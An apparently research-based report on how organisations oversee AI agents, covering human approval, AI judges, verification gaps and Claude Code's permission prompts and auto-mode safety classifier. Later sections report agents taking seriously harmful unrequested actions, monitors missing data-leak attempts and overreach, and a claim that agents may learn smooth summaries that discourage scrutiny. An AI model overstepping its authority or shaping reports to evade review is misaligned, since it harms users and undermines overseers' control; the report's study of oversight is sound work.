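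Sixteen of the 20 teams fix much of the agent's workflow in advance. An AI agent for insurance, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage, such as deciding whether a case needs a person. A fixed order probably makes checking easier, because a reviewer knows what each stage should produce. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in 138 conference talks by practitioners. Companies that automated a whole process often used tightly controlled workflows, while interactive assistants had more freedom. Many teams also started with simple tasks and gradually expanded the agent's autonomy. Conference speakers usually have something working to present, so these talks lean towards successful projects.

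Teams said in interviews that they release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes do less harm there and experts are nearby. In the survey, 52% of 67 agents mainly served employees and 40% served external customers. A single survey cannot show whether the employee-facing agents will later be released to customers. Of the 20 systems covered in the interviews, 15 already served outside businesses, though the user was often a specialist, such as a nurse, who could check the result.

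Teams also require a person to approve or carry out critical steps. This is easier when nobody is waiting for an immediate answer, as in 15 of the 20 cases. A voice agent cannot stop during a phone call for a supervisor to approve its next sentence. The interviews did not measure how carefully people look before they approve.

According to Pan and colleagues, these limits let teams check the final output instead of ensuring that every action is correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs misses errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. This objection is strongest for agents that can change live systems, because they may do harm before anyone sees the output. A final check may be enough for an agent that can only write recommendations, if the reviewer can judge them.

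A company may give an agent more tasks if it restricts what the agent can do. For example, the company can let the outage agent investigate critical systems because the agent cannot change them. This would fit the idea that clear oversight increases delegation, but the interviews do not show which tasks the teams would have kept from their agents without these limits.

### A coding agent and an insurance agent

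Teams can quickly check the work of an agent that migrates code by seeing whether the changed program compiles and passes the existing tests. Another agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurers to approve treatment. According to Pan and colleagues, the true signals about its work come only through consequences such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. A nurse can catch some mistakes earlier by reading the file, but that takes time, and the nurse may not know what the insurer will decide.

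The delay also slows improvement. A coding team can try several versions of its agent in a week and compare their test results. An insurance team that changes its agent on Monday may not know for weeks whether the new version is better. Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of verification includes the delay, but not the value of learning from one version before building the next.

Tests also have limits, because a program can pass all of them and still fail in a situation they don't cover. Three interviewed teams struggled to fit agents into the automated testing they already used for ordinary software, because an agent can give different responses to the same input, and software often cannot evaluate them.

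If teams give more freedom to agents whose work is easy to check, coding agents should have more freedom than insurance agents. Some of the interviews fit this prediction. Only one team let its agent explore without a fixed plan, and that agent worked in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests of its final output. The insurance agent had to follow a set sequence of steps.

The outage agent fits this pattern less well. Pan and colleagues list agents of this type among those with strong signals of correctness, yet this one is not allowed to execute its own fixes. A wrong change to a live system can do immediate damage, which finding the error quickly does not undo. A migration agent's errors can stay in the sandbox, so it may have more freedom because its mistakes are harmless there, as well as because it has tests. Twenty varied cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

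### Are agents pushed towards work that saves time?

Pan and colleagues suggest that teams favour agents that save time because other benefits are harder to verify. A team can count working hours before and after it introduces an agent, but it may have to wait years to find out whether the agent has reduced the risk of a rare accident. Among 66 survey respondents, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for using an agent and 72% gave fewer hours of human work. Only 18% wanted to reduce the need for knowledge from several fields, and 12% wanted to reduce risk.

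These answers are consistent with the suggestion but do not test it. The survey had no questions about how hard each benefit was to verify or how soon errors came to light, so nobody can compare teams with easy checks to teams with hard ones. Companies also buy a lot of ordinary software to save time, and that habit could produce the same answers. A proper test would also need data on projects that teams considered and rejected.

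A team may find it easy to measure the hours an agent saves but hard to tell whether its work is right. The insurance agent, for example, was deployed partly because it saved clinicians time, even though feedback on its work was slow. A team that measures only the hours can miss a loss. If the invoice agent saves ten clerk hours a day at €30 an hour, the manufacturer records a gain of €300 a day, but one unnoticed duplicate payment of €1,000 every three days would more than cancel it.

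Vendor surveys are similarly mixed. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* found that coding was the leading use, with 86% of organisations using agents for production code and many reporting time savings. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* found that teams favour predictable tasks whose impact they can track. However, in LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, the most common main uses were customer service (26.5%) and research and data analysis (24.4%), where there is usually no equivalent of a program's tests. Customers may complain quickly about a bad answer, but an error in a market analysis can go unnoticed for months. The evidence suggests that teams like benefits they can measure, but it does not show that they avoid work whose quality is hard to judge.

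### Using one model to judge another

Seven of the 20 interviewed teams used AI judges while their agents were running, and all seven also used human review. Typically, the judge scored each final response and the system accepted those above a threshold. Experts reviewed the rest, plus a random sample of the accepted responses, for example 5%.

If the manufacturer did this, its clerks would review only the doubtful invoices and a small sample of the others. The arrangement works if the judge gives low scores to the agent's mistakes. A 5% sample can reveal over time that bad payments are getting past the judge, but on average it will miss 95% of them.

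AI judges can do well when the criteria are clear. *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, compared verdicts from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 with those of human reviewers on 60 subtasks, half of which the model had marked as passed and half as failed. Two people reviewed each subtask without seeing the model's verdict. The reviewers agreed with each other on 93.3% of the subtasks, and the model agreed with them in 112 of 120 comparisons, also 93.3%.

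In everyday use, failures may be much rarer, and a high rate of agreement then means little. Suppose 3 of the manufacturer's 300 daily invoices contain an error. A judge that approves all 300 will agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time and catch none of the errors. A company that wants to rely on a judge needs to know the judge's recall, the share of real errors it finds.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automatic gate that passed or failed test conversations with an agent their own company had built to take food and drink orders. They ran the conversations, reviewed the transcripts by hand and compared their findings with the gate's results. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had confirmed. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, which included the first batch, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught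 none.

In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it put 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The company's gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke a hard-coded rule, so nothing the judge reported could stop the agent. The experiment is better evidence about this company's gate than about how well AI judges find errors, because the number of notes does not show how many were right.

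The gate's blindness also affects any estimate of the agent's error rate. If a gate raises no false alarms, the true rate equals the flagged rate divided by the gate's recall:

True error rate = flagged rate / recall

If a gate with a recall of 22% flags 2% of conversations, the estimated share of faulty conversations is about 9%. If it flags nothing, the estimate is zero whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that automated judging cannot replace human review. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that the AI score every output and people score a subset, scoring more where the AI predicts their judgement poorly.

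A judge may also miss errors because it lacks the right evidence. A judge that sees only an invoice agent's explanation cannot detect that the delivery note shows 300 brackets instead of 400, but one with its own tools could open the note. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. Access to more evidence therefore does not guarantee a better verdict, although those benchmarks mostly tested whether judges shared human preferences, not whether they could find missing evidence. For voice agents, *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that AI judges were useful for a first pass but differed most from people on safety measures, where a missed error may matter most.

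In a June 2026 survey reported by Machine Learning Times, half of the organisations surveyed said that in the past year they had released an agent or other AI feature that passed internal evaluations and then failed in front of customers. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

### What has changed since 2025

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Agents have since improved greatly, as their scores on the Remote Labor Index show. Teams that limited their agent's steps because it kept making mistakes may have relaxed those limits. Better models help the insurance team less, because it still has to wait to learn whether a decision was right.

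Later figures on evaluation are similar to those of Pan and colleagues. LangChain, which sells tools for building and testing agents, surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025. It found that 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used AI judges, compared with 74% and 52% in Pan and colleagues' much smaller sample. The difference in human review could easily be due to chance. LangChain also found that 22.8% of organisations with agents in production did not evaluate them at all. Some employees at these organisations may still read what the agents produce, but the figure is a sign that unchecked use is fairly common.

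Comparable data on step limits are harder to find. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* reports that 59% of requests to its customers' agents involved a single service call and 18% involved three or more. These figures come from actual use in 2026, but one call can contain many steps, and the records do not show when a person intervened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that its coding agent was working longer without interruption. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 52.3% check the result when the agent has finished, while 30.8% review changes step by step. Coding has unusually good tests, so other kinds of work may have changed less.

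The news site VentureBeat has surveyed companies on whether they let agents or their changes go live after automated tests alone, which is close to unchecked use. The share that already did so or planned to within a year was 66% in June 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports 75% in July and 56% in August. Company policy is unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so much of the variation probably comes from differences in who answered and how the questions were worded. The June total also combines the 34% that already allowed it for low-risk agents with the 33% that were only preparing to.

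Pan and colleagues' main figures also leave out agents that never reached a pilot. If teams abandon the projects they cannot check, the remaining agents will look well controlled, whether or not the controls helped anyone adopt them. About a third of LangChain's respondents named quality as the main barrier to production, but some may have meant that their agents worked badly and others that they could not tell how well their agents worked.

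## What kept agents out of production in a study of twelve companies

In an interview study published in May 2026, 16 practitioners at 12 companies discussed how they use AI to develop software. Several described agents that worked in trials but had not reached production, meaning the company's regular development process. An agent that sorts bug reports every day is in production even if none of its output reaches a customer.

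The researchers rated each company's production use on a six-level scale, and no company got past Level 3.

| Level | What AI does in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists individual employees | 7 |
| 2 | Automates specific tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Agents pass tasks and results to one another | 1 |

All 12 companies use AI, but at four of them, agents could do work in trials that the company had not brought into production. The researchers call this a verification gap, because the company can get an agent to do the work but cannot check the result well enough to rely on it.

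The researchers recruited through professional networks and mostly reached people who already knew a lot about AI, so general suspicion of AI probably does not explain the gap. However, the sample is too small and selective to show how common the gap is.

### Tasks that companies withheld

One of the four companies avoids using AI-written embedded code, which runs inside machines such as a car's brake controller, in production. The company has built AI tools for Python, a general-purpose language, but its developers find large pieces of generated embedded code too hard to review in full. Its agents also lack information that a developer would use to track down a fault. This information comes from the compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions.

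A company that works on safety-critical car software has built a system of agents to assess risks. An engineer gives the system a description of a function and a list of ways it could malfunction. The system works out the combinations of circumstances in which each malfunction could occur, sends them to specialised agents that rate how severe the result would be, and compiles a table of requirements. A person evaluates the finished table but stays out of the earlier steps to avoid biasing them.

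This system remains an experiment because safety rules require the company to document and validate the limits of a tool's behaviour before its engineers use it, and nobody has been able to do this for the agents. If the agents rate a brake failure as minor in one situation, the company cannot say where else they would make the same mistake. A cap on the number of steps, which many deployed agents have, would not help because a short run can also end in a wrong rating.

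Another company's agents have cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours. They work inside a coding assistant, and the company has not let them run the whole development process. One reason is that the same prompt can produce quite different code depending on the model version, so teams in different regions can end up with conflicting changes. The company must also be able to reproduce old versions of its software, so it needs AI vendors to guarantee access to a model for years and to hand the model over if they go bankrupt.

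The remaining company was still evaluating agents that help with code review. They may have been out of production only because the trial was unfinished, so this case is weaker evidence that companies withhold tasks from agents.

### Missing information and missing qualification

According to the researchers, the gap exists because agents lack information that a company's developers have, and because the company has no scalable way to qualify what agents produce. Qualifying a tool means establishing in advance what it does reliably and where it fails.

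Eleven of the 12 companies had trouble giving AI the information it needed. It was spread across code, regulations, requirements and support tickets, in different formats and departments. Some companies built systems that search these documents and pass relevant extracts to the model. According to participants at the car company, this worked well for simple questions about well-organised documents but failed when the answer depended on several parts of a complex system. The one company without this problem used AI mostly for brainstorming, research and writing requirements, and its staff supplied everything the AI needed.

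To qualify code, companies already have software that scans it for common faults and runs tests. These tools can check whether a function is well formed and passes its tests, but not whether it meets a requirement that depends on a safety standard and two design documents. The companies trusted only people to judge that, and the amount people can review does not increase when agents produce more code.

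Better information would make an agent right more often, but it would not document when the agent is wrong. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026) reports on focus groups with ten senior experts from four companies. Engineers at one large electronics company found that a model became much better once it had access to the compiler. They still did not know how to certify an agent when the underlying model keeps changing. They can rebuild an old product with an archived ten-year-old compiler, but they have no equivalent for the language model.

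Conversely, a perfect qualification procedure could show that an agent is unreliable in the company's own programming language, but it would not supply the information the agent lacks about that language. The two problems also make each other worse, because reviewers find it harder to spot errors in code that relies on unfamiliar conventions. More capable models should help with missing information but may make qualification harder, since each release is a different tool for a regulated company to qualify.

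The same two problems appear outside software companies. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) draws on 33 interviews at 28 companies, deliberately including some that had not adopted AI. One engineer had asked 22 of his employer's experts where they kept their data and counted 26 different sources. Companies also said they could not use AI for mission-critical work until they could verify it to the same standard as their other engineering tools. An engineer at a defence robotics company wanted to be able to trace any malfunction to the exact line of code that caused it, which is much harder with a language model.

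Some companies check each result instead of qualifying the agent. An engineering manager at a major defence contractor told Edwards and colleagues that AI decisions go through the same checkpoints as human ones, and that the company approves whatever passes. This may work as long as reviewers can keep up and checkpoints designed to catch human mistakes also catch an agent's.

A company can also reduce what it has to qualify by limiting what the agent can do. *Assistance to Autonomy* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) describes a system that helps decide whether car software is ready for release. One agent plans the analysis, and another carries it out using only actions from a fixed list. The researchers consider this restriction key to the system's adoption. Engineers can see from the list everything the second agent can do, but not whether the first agent's plan is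 sensible. A similar restriction would help less with the risk-assessment agents, because the errors they might make are in judging severity.

### What manual review costs

At one safety-regulated company in the twelve-company study, two people must review every code change. Suppose an engineer takes three hours to write a change and two colleagues each take half an hour to review it, four hours in total. If an agent writes the change and the engineer spends half an hour instructing it, the company saves time only if each review takes less than 1 hour 45 minutes. With a single reviewer, the limit would be three hours.

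Reviewing an agent's code can easily take longer than reviewing a colleague's, because no colleague can explain why the code looks as it does. Some participants found it faster to write code from scratch than to review the AI's code. In Huang and colleagues' model, these participants are past the threshold at which manual work becomes the better choice.

A larger survey suggests this experience is common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 59% said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% said they do so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. These answers do not separate time spent checking from time spent writing instructions or fixing mistakes. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with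 the code agents generate, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looks plausible.

Faster agents also put more strain on reviewers. If a team that used to write 20 changes a week now receives 60 from its agents, and each change needs two half-hour reviews, reviewing takes 60 hours a week instead of 20. The company can't use most of the extra output until it finds more reviewers or reviews less carefully.

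### Were the agents simply not good enough?

Some of the interviews suggest that these companies kept agents out of production because nobody could predict where the agents would fail, though poor work may also have been a reason. A participant at the car company said that engineers in safety-related fields need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before they can use it. By that standard, a program that always misreads one file format could be acceptable, because engineers can avoid that format, while an agent that makes fewer but unpredictable mistakes could not.

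The company at Level 3 also shows that agents with known faults can reach production. Its agents do worse in long exchanges with one another, and an error by one can spread to the rest. The company uses them anyway for lower-risk analytical work that has no formal qualification requirement, and people still review code changes. However, it also has a modern cloud platform designed for agents and no old systems to connect them to, so the lack of a qualification requirement may not be why its agents reached production.

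Other evidence supports the objection. Five companies, including all four whose trials were ahead of production, work with proprietary languages, tools or protocols, and all five said that AI performed poorly on them. At the car company and one other, extra documentation and further training of the model improved the results, but not enough to meet the company's quality criteria. The researchers conclude that practitioners are waiting for ways to inform and verify agents rather than for more capable ones. That conclusion is too strong for companies whose agents still perform poorly on proprietary languages, tools or protocols.

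The study reports no error rates that could show whether qualification or poor performance kept the agents out of production. The car company could test this by running its agents on past risk assessments and having experts compare the agents' ratings with those of human assessors, without knowing which were which. If the agents did as well as the humans and the company still could not approve them, qualification would be the obstacle. If they did worse, the company would have a good reason to reject them regardless of the rules.

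Such a comparison needs a sound measure of quality, as a trial at the car supplier AUMOVIO shows. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that writes code and can check it against rules based on the industry's standards. On functions written in C, the best model averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules, compared with 2.45 for AUMOVIO's own production code. A manager could not tell from these numbers alone whether the assistant was the better programmer.

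But the checker only matched patterns in the code's text. It rewarded functions that test every input for missing values, and penalised engineers who left out a test because another part of the program already did the test. It could not apply rules that depend on what the code means, and the team did not measure whether the generated code worked. In C++, where the rules put more weight on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers' code had fewer violations than any model's (0.84 against 1.25 for the best model).

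Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time. Their caution was reasonable, because the available scores could not show that the code was good. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4, are now well out of date, but a newer model's score on the same checker would be just as hard to interpret.

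*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) describes an experiment with 64 agent runs on ten small programming tasks. It compared an ordinary description of the problem with an explicit contract that set out the task, the agent's authority and the conditions for accepting the work. Some runs also required the agent to supply evidence in a set format. The contracts made the results easier to review but not more correct, because the models could already do the tasks. This suggests that a company could get better at judging an agent without waiting for a better one, though the experiment used a toy codebase with none of the car company's regulations or scattered documents.

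### How people choose which tasks to keep

The twelve-company study relies on participants' accounts of their employers' decisions. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) offers more direct evidence of which tasks people withhold from AI, because its participants chose how to use AI during coding sessions. One readily used it for project planning but said he would not use it for debugging because he did not trust it. Another avoided the debugging task because it lacked a complete specification.

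Neither reason is the effort of checking, although an incomplete specification also makes it hard to tell whether a fix is right. The observations come from individuals in a research session, so they do not show how a company with formal rules would decide.

People also withhold tasks from agents for reasons unrelated to the agents' quality. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Better oversight would probably not change this, and companies might not want it to, since they need people who can review an agent's work.

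If difficulty of verification is the main obstacle, agents should be most common where software can test their output. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, who also conducted the twelve-company interviews, reviewed 92 published studies of agents in software development and concluded that this is true. Only 13 of the studies took place in industry, and five of those were about testing and quality assurance. But none of the 12 studies about writing code took place in industry, even though tests can check code and coding was the leading use of agents in Anthropic's company survey. One of the three studies about software design took place in industry, a higher share than for testing. These counts are too small to show much about what companies use.

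Wu and colleagues found that the type of work also explained little of how much autonomy developers gave their agents. Developers gave high autonomy most often for testing (53%) and least often for planning (34%), which fits the idea that they give agents more autonomy when work is easy to check. But the type of work accounted for only 2.1% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 27.6% for differences between developers. Most of the variation remained unexplained. A finer measure of how easy the work is to check might explain more, because a broad category such as testing includes both easy and difficult checks.

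Edwards and colleagues heard of one case in which easier checking did lead to adoption. An engineer at Cyvl, which uses AI to inspect roads, said that one customer was hesitant to adopt the company's tool but became much more willing after learning that it could download the data behind the AI's results and check them in its own software.

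## Approving each action of a coding agent

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. When fixing a bug, for example, it could read the code freely but would stop for approval before editing a file and again before running the tests. This could add up to hundreds of requests over a working day. Anthropic has published detailed data on how people respond to such requests. The data mostly concern how far individual developers let the agent act, with little on whether their employers use agents or which tasks those employers assign to agents.

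Developers can reduce the number of approval prompts by writing a rule that always allows a certain command, running the agent in a sandbox, or switching the prompts off. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox is safe but takes work, because the developer has to configure each new capability. Switching the prompts off takes no work but gives no protection.

Many developers switch off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start without them. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some commands automatically, and many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python. A rule that broad permits almost anything, because the agent can write a short program to do what would otherwise need approval.

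### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

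Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which newcomers check each action beforehand and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data fit that account, but some of the increase may reflect who kept using the tool rather than a change in anyone's habits. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study came out, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who tried the tool and gave up never reached 750 sessions. Anthropic also acknowledges that new users started with approval prompts because that was the default setting.

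Interruptions would probably rise under automatic approval even if users paid no more attention than before, because they could no longer reject a bad action at the prompt and would have to interrupt the agent instead. The two rates are also separate averages, so they do not show that the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who interrupt. If most interruptions came from people who still approved by hand, the automatically approved sessions could be largely unsupervised.

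Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions, suggests that much of the correction happens after the agent responds. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back against its response after about 46% of prompts. A study that counts only approvals and interruptions would miss most of this supervision.

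### What a high approval rate can mean

Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it gave a figure of 97%. It considers this a sign of approval fatigue, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful people reviewing a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything. If reviewers reject only bad actions, then:

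Approval rate = 1 − (share of actions that are bad × share of bad actions caught)

Very different situations can produce the same 97%:

| Bad actions per 100 | Share caught | Approval rate | Bad actions approved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| 6 | 50% | 97% | 3 |
| 30 | 10% | 97% | 27 |

People also reject harmless actions because they prefer a different approach, so a reviewer who misses every harmful action could still have an approval rate of 97%. The rise from 93% is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the mix of prompts may have changed.

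Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything they are shown. The difference does not show that 3% is too low, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command does, and rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for changes.

A better test is to plant a bad action and see whether the reviewer catches it. Anthropic hired a research vendor to do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. If the timing was not randomised, part of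 the drop could also come from differences between testers, because those who click fastest get through the most prompts.

The testers' 13.6% catch rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary users. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful, but they had no project of their own to protect. If users caught 13.6% of bad actions and rejected nothing else, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of the agent's proposed actions were bad, which is hard to believe when most prompts are for routine commands. Either ordinary users catch more than the testers did, or many of their rejections have nothing to do with danger.

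A second experiment also found that people approved actions they should have refused. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of those that overstepped the agent's authority.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests several other signals that a company could collect:

- whether reviewers take longer over complicated actions than over simple ones
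- whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire
- whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise
- whether they catch errors that the company has planted
- whether their past approvals hold up when someone re-examines them

Review time is weaker evidence than planted errors or re-examined approvals, because a developer may have good reason to approve a familiar command in a second. The paper warns that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure.

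### When attention is not the problem

Even an attentive reviewer cannot judge an action if the approval prompt leaves out necessary information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such failures need a better prompt rather than a more alert reviewer. Incident reports cannot show how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when it works.

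Developers also seem to treat an agent's actions as needing less review than its code. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about seven types of action, such as deleting files or reading passwords. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. Code review would not make up for unreviewed actions, because a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the finished code.

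Developers who knew about the risks were no more cautious than others. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives developers something concrete to check. These developers may also simply be more careful.

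### Whether people notice that they have stopped checking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its work without evaluating it. Some did so deliberately because the task mattered little or they were short of time. One described a gradual change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, for example when the AI cited an article that did not exist. People who don't notice a lapse cannot report it, so surveys such as Wu and colleagues' may understate how common careless approval is.

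Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In 71 of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 tasks. They fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 (39%).

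Most failures came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. Participants reran the example they already had, or asked the agent to check its own code. To find the billing defect, they could have entered a charge and an equal refund and checked whether the balance came to zero. In five tasks, a participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect.

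This experiment tested how participants reviewed finished code, not how they responded to permission prompts. The share who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the 39% is not a general estimate of how well people check. The experiment does show that a log full of test runs and follow-up questions is weak evidence of effective checking. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the fix itself.

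People may pay attention again after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had obviously failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in that second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Watching instead of approving

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the problem gets worse over time. People who stop doing the work lose the skills to check it, as Catalini and colleagues also warn, and they understand less of what the agent is doing. This leaves them least prepared when a rare failure requires them to intervene. Agents trained on human approvals may also learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny, if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly. This position paper relies largely on research into earlier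 automation and other AI tools, and it does not track whether people get worse at overseeing agents over time.

Anthropic's February study supports the more optimistic view that experienced users stop approving each action because they have found a better way to supervise. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, though the cause may be a better agent, which needs less correction, rather than better supervision.

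Users' understanding of the task may matter more than their familiarity with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 28% to 33% of sessions succeeded with evidence such as passing tests, compared with 15% among novices. The ratings partly depended on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so they are not fully independent of how the session went.

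Dissanayake and colleagues found something similar using a more objective measure. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but its result is a reason to doubt that 750 sessions with Claude Code would by themselves make someone a better supervisor.

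Watching also seems to serve a different purpose from approving. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but not when a single command deletes a database before anyone has read it.

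Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, appeared irreversible. A developer who watches most of the work and approves only the irreversible actions could therefore lose little protection. Watching may be less useful outside software. The manufacturer's clerk could watch the invoice agent work and still not know whether the March consultancy took place.

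### An automatic check in place of the prompt

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, but initially left it optional for large companies. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews potentially harmful actions before they run and blocks the risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission.

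Anthropic's early tests found that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that anyone who carefully approves every action by hand might be worse off switching to auto mode.

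Most people apparently don't check commands carefully before approving them. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding their approval would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. This suggests that a tired person adds little as a second check, at least for commands as plainly dangerous as these.

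Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier projects. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the sessions.

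All these tests come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval does not make people safe, but wants more independent confirmation, particularly that auto mode can stop attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

It is less clear whether replacing the prompts leads people to give agents more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submit about 25% more code changes, but the keenest users may have adopted it first. Auto mode can also increase oversight. The software company Gusto introduced it because engineers tired of permission prompts were bypassing the checks entirely, so for them it added a check.

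Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of 175 responses, 66% mentioned more reliable work, and 59% mentioned at least one of three kinds of control: seeing what the agent does, limiting what it can do, and undoing what it has done. These answers describe what developers say they would do, and they vary with the question. Among the 90 developers who also named one thing they would fix or add, 32% had mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% chose limits as their one improvement.

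## How managers review work attributed to an "AI employee"

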